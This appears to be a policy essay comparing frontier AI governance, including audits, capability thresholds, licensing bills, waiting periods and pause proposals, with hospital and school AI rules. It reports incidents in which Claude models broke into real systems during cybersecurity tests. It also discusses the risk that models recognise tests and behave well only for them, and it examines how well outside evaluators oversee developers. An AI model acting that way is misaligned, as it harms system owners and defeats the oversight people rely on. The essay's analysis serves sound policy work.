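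American federal policy still relies mostly on promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and they have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

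On that timetable, auditors will be in place before the standards are ready. The Joint Commission's hospital certification has a related weakness, because it assesses a hospital's process and not its tools. Similarly, an auditor of frontier AI could confirm that a company followed its framework even if the framework's tests were too weak to find the danger.

### Thresholds as review triggers

A capability threshold is a type of review trigger. Hospital policies suggest that such triggers fail when their wording lets someone decide that nothing important has happened. Mount Sinai's trigger, for example, is a "material" change, but "material" is not defined.

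Something similar has already happened with frontier AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were close to automating AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is much less useful if well-informed people can't agree on whether it has been crossed.

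One problem is that models now score so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Such scores can show that a model is very capable, but not how far its ability exceeds what the hardest questions require.

The threshold also has to leave time to respond. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every $d$ months, the company tests for it every $T$ months, and stronger safeguards take $L$ months to build. The ability can grow by a factor of $2^{(T+L)/d}$ before the safeguards are ready, so the company should set its threshold no higher than

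$$2^{-(T+L)/d}$$

of the dangerous level. If $T$ and $L$ are both three months and the ability doubles every six months, the threshold should be at half the dangerous level. If progress speeds up and the ability doubles every two months, the threshold should be at one-eighth. A company that keeps the old threshold will be too late, even if it runs every test on schedule.

The calculation assumes steady growth. Anthropic says one limitation of its misalignment assessment is that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale." If that happens, a model could go from well below the threshold to well above the dangerous level between two tests.

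The hospital evidence is fairly reliable here, because vague wording and slow reviews cause the same problem whatever the tool does. A threshold would work better if it named an observable event, such as a model completing a set share of the company's own research tasks unaided, and if someone outside the company decided when that event had occurred.

### Accepting a low risk without ruling out misalignment

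Anthropic's case on misalignment consists of eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Two others are that unknown, severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

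These judgements are compatible. Let $m$ be the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, $c$ the chance that such a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and $s$ the chance that the safeguards then fail. The risk is

$$m \times c \times s.$$

Suppose $m$ is 5%, $c$ is 1% and $s$ is 40%. The risk is then 1 in 5,000, mainly because $c$ is so low. If the next model raises $c$ to 50% and the other two stay the same, the risk rises to 1 in 100. In this invented example, a reviewer could accept a low rating in October and have good reason to reject the same rating for a later model.

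A safety argument that depends mainly on limited capabilities can go out of date, as did the policy clauses that did worst in the wording test. A university can take its time rewriting an outdated clause, but a developer would have to notice that its argument no longer held before anything went seriously wrong.

In its February report, Anthropic called the risk from automated research very low. METR (2026) agreed in May, although it found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR relied partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A hospital might similarly adopt a tool on thin evidence and feel reassured when nobody complains. That approach works for draft discharge summaries if mistakes come to light quickly, but it works badly for a harm that may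 give no warning.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Still, they were judging the company's argument with little independent evidence to test it against.

### Transparency reports as disclosure

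Anthropic's risk reports reveal much more about failures than student declarations, which don't require students to disclose anything as unflattering. In its August report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safeguard for its chemical and biological risk category, which it hadn't noticed earlier. It also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

A company may still fail to find what it is supposed to disclose. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. LSE similarly found more AI use when it asked its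 students a second time.

Outside reviewers can't always show readers why they reached a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since a full account of how AI speeds up research could also show others how to do it. But readers must take much of METR's reasoning on trust, as patients must when they are told that a clinician reviewed an AI draft but not how carefully. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

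Even full publication might not show how large the risk is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that talk of auditing and verification is premature, because companies don't make structured claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

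If companies behave like students, they will disclose less when honesty hurts them more than silence, but the comparison is loose. A company is more likely to be exposed than a student working alone at home, because its employees may talk to journalists or regulators and SB 53 protects certain whistleblowers. Disclosure may also be less harmful to a company that wants a reputation for safety. But the most candid developer can look the most dangerous if its rivals publish less. A common format would reduce this problem, as it would for student declarations. Regulators could require every company to report the same things, including which tests have saturated and which safeguards have failed.

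### Approval before release

In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three major bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward. None had become law. Under each bill, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
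|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval | Government can block dangerous models | Required before every release of an advanced model | Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Federal limits on the pace of development | None | None | Yes, if the regulator sets them |

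MONITOR comes closest to a hospital's approved-tool list. A hospital can't stop a vendor from replacing the model behind an approved discharge tool, but under MONITOR a licensing authority could refuse to let the developer release the replacement.

UW Medicine's reviewers can approve tools without good evidence of how often they fail, and hospital experience suggests that regulators of frontier AI will do the same. Their job would be harder because the failures that matter most are so rare. By the 3/n approximation, ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million independent trials without a failure. A regulator would probably have to rely instead on arguments about what the model can't do, which have the weakness that METR's October review exposed.

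Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects contested judgement calls about blocking models to be unavoidable, given the state of the science. Lifland still supports giving the government the power to block them, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own products.

Timing is another problem for licensing. New OpenAI models have appeared on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard about every two months since July. If a licence took two months, the next model could be ready by the time each approval was granted. That is tolerable if the next model also has to wait for approval, but companies would press hard for quick decisions. Hospitals that tested AI more thoroughly seemed to adopt it somewhat later without giving it up. This is mildly encouraging, but no hospital stood to lose billions of dollars by waiting.

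Approval before release may also come too late. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models less likely to come from outside customers' use than from use inside the company, where staff might give a model access to research code and computing power. A licence that covers only release would leave earlier internal use unregulated. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal use as well, which fits this risk better.

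Under the SAFE AI Act, emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. A company that develops a new model every two months could develop nine in that time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello. Congress could shorten the delay by first requiring the reports and access that companies have already promised, then phasing in new technical standards later.

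### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier generally. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits.

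The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later models. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

A waiting period is a moratorium on one use, and the value-of-waiting example shows that waiting is worthwhile only if it produces evidence that could change the decision. A frontier AI developer is better placed to gather that evidence than New York's schools are, because it can test the new model throughout a 60-day wait, while the schools' pilots leave out the younger children the ban covers. But the developer should say in advance what result would make it wait longer, which Mamdani did not do for New York's moratorium.

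A waiting period would delay advanced AI by less than its supporters might hope. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

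The two estimates agree well, but they aren't independent, because both come from models by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland stresses the high uncertainty and assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. In practice, a company might judge that an update isn't "significantly" more capable and use it at once. Ten such updates could add up to a large advance without causing a delay. "Significantly" therefore needs a definition as much as Mount Sinai's "material" does.

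Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research than block models that cross capability thresholds. A cap is closer to what Kaplow calls a rule, because an inspector could check it by counting chips, without judging what a model can do. It would still go out of date as better algorithms get more research from the same chips. The SAFE AI Act would allow limits on the growth of capabilities or on the inputs to development.

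### The case for a longer pause or a ban

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. A driver who doesn't know where the edge is has to stop, because slowing down isn't enough. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and dangerous capability. Adding fourteen days to each generation would provide only 84 more days.

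Lifland also wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries could then negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

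Some senators want more than a pause. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and that Kennedy and Josh Hawley had their own bills. In September, senators didn't expect any of the three proposals to advance soon.

School bans suggest that a pause on frontier AI development would work mainly on what whoever imposes it controls. Los Angeles schools can block chatbots on their own laptops but not on students' phones, and a pause in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. But a pause would be easier to enforce than a school ban, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which few companies can afford. Inspectors would have far fewer places to check than a school district with hundreds of thousands of students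 does.

A longer pause would also be more useful for frontier AI than for schools. Vendors will keep replacing their products during a school moratorium, but a pause in development would stop that. Researchers could then study the same models for three years, and their findings would still apply at the end. This is a good argument for a pause, provided that the pause doesn't also halt the safety research that needs the models.

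None of this shows that a pause would do more good than harm. The school moratoria offer almost no evidence about results, since the recommendations in New York aren't due until April 2027, and New York City's schools don't face the competition that AI developers do. School and hospital rules also provide no evidence about whether China would wait.

### Regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that Anthropic wants rules it can easily meet and smaller competitors can't. Amodei had already complained in September that the company's advocacy gets it accused of hype and regulatory capture.

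Evidence from hospitals gives some support to the charge that such rules favor large companies. Thorough testing takes money and expertise, and independent hospitals do much less of it than hospitals in larger systems. If every AI developer had to host evaluators and prepare a long risk report, the largest companies could comply most easily. Congress could limit this effect by applying the rules only to frontier models, which small companies rarely build.

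A company can also shape a law to make it weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood, and argued that it could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. According to Mowshowitz, the draft would also have overridden a good deal of state law.

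The November essay is less open to that complaint. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A waiting period would also restrict Anthropic, which would have to leave its best research tool unused. The October draft and the November essay are hard to reconcile, so lawmakers would do better to judge each clause by whom it restrains than to guess at the company's motives.

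### Where the comparison is weakest

Hospitals and schools learn from many small failures. A ward, for example, can estimate a discharge tool's error rate within a month. Nobody can estimate the rate of AI catastrophes this way, and waiting for the first one would mean failing to prevent it.

Developers have far more data than any hospital. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. But three of the four were among the 141,000 transcripts in the first search, a rate of about one in 47,000, which is more than 2,000 times higher. All four came from tests built by the same partner company, with a faulty setup that connected the models to the internet. The average over all the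 logs hides this cluster, just as an average error rate hides wrong doses for children.

More data doesn't help if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. An oral exam works because the examiner controls the conditions, and a student who knows it is an exam still has to answer the questions. A model that recognises a test could behave well only for the test, and Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Almost the reverse happened in the cybersecurity incidents, where Claude attacked real systems after being told that it was in a simulation. In both cases, the tester needs to know what the model takes its situation to be, which is hardly a concern with a discharge tool.

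Schools and hospitals are also users of AI, so they can stop using a tool that fails. A hospital can switch off a tool that writes discharge instructions and have nurses write them again. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that it has published or someone has stolen. Hospitals' experience shows that a short trial is often better than a long wait, but this lesson applies to frontier models only while a mistake can still be undone. It fits a new coding assistant much better than a model that could help design a weapon or copy itself to other computers.

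A hospital usually wants to know if a vendor's tool is bad, because it will have to treat any patients the tool injures. A frontier AI developer has a conflict of interest, because it has invested heavily in its model and also holds most of the evidence against it. The closest hospital parallel is Mount Sinai's practice of letting a tool's sponsor help review it. Having another department check a sample would largely fix the problem at a hospital, but it would work less well at a frontier company, where staff in other departments have the same employer and often own its shares.

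The independence of outside evaluators therefore matters much more for frontier AI. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

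METR's published reviews are evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, because METR contradicted Anthropic on important points and Anthropic allowed publication. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR can only publish its doubts, and sometimes needs the company's permission to do so. A bank cannot remove its supervisor over a critical report. An evaluator inside an AI company would have comparable standing only if a law guaranteed its access and gave a regulator the power to act on its findings.
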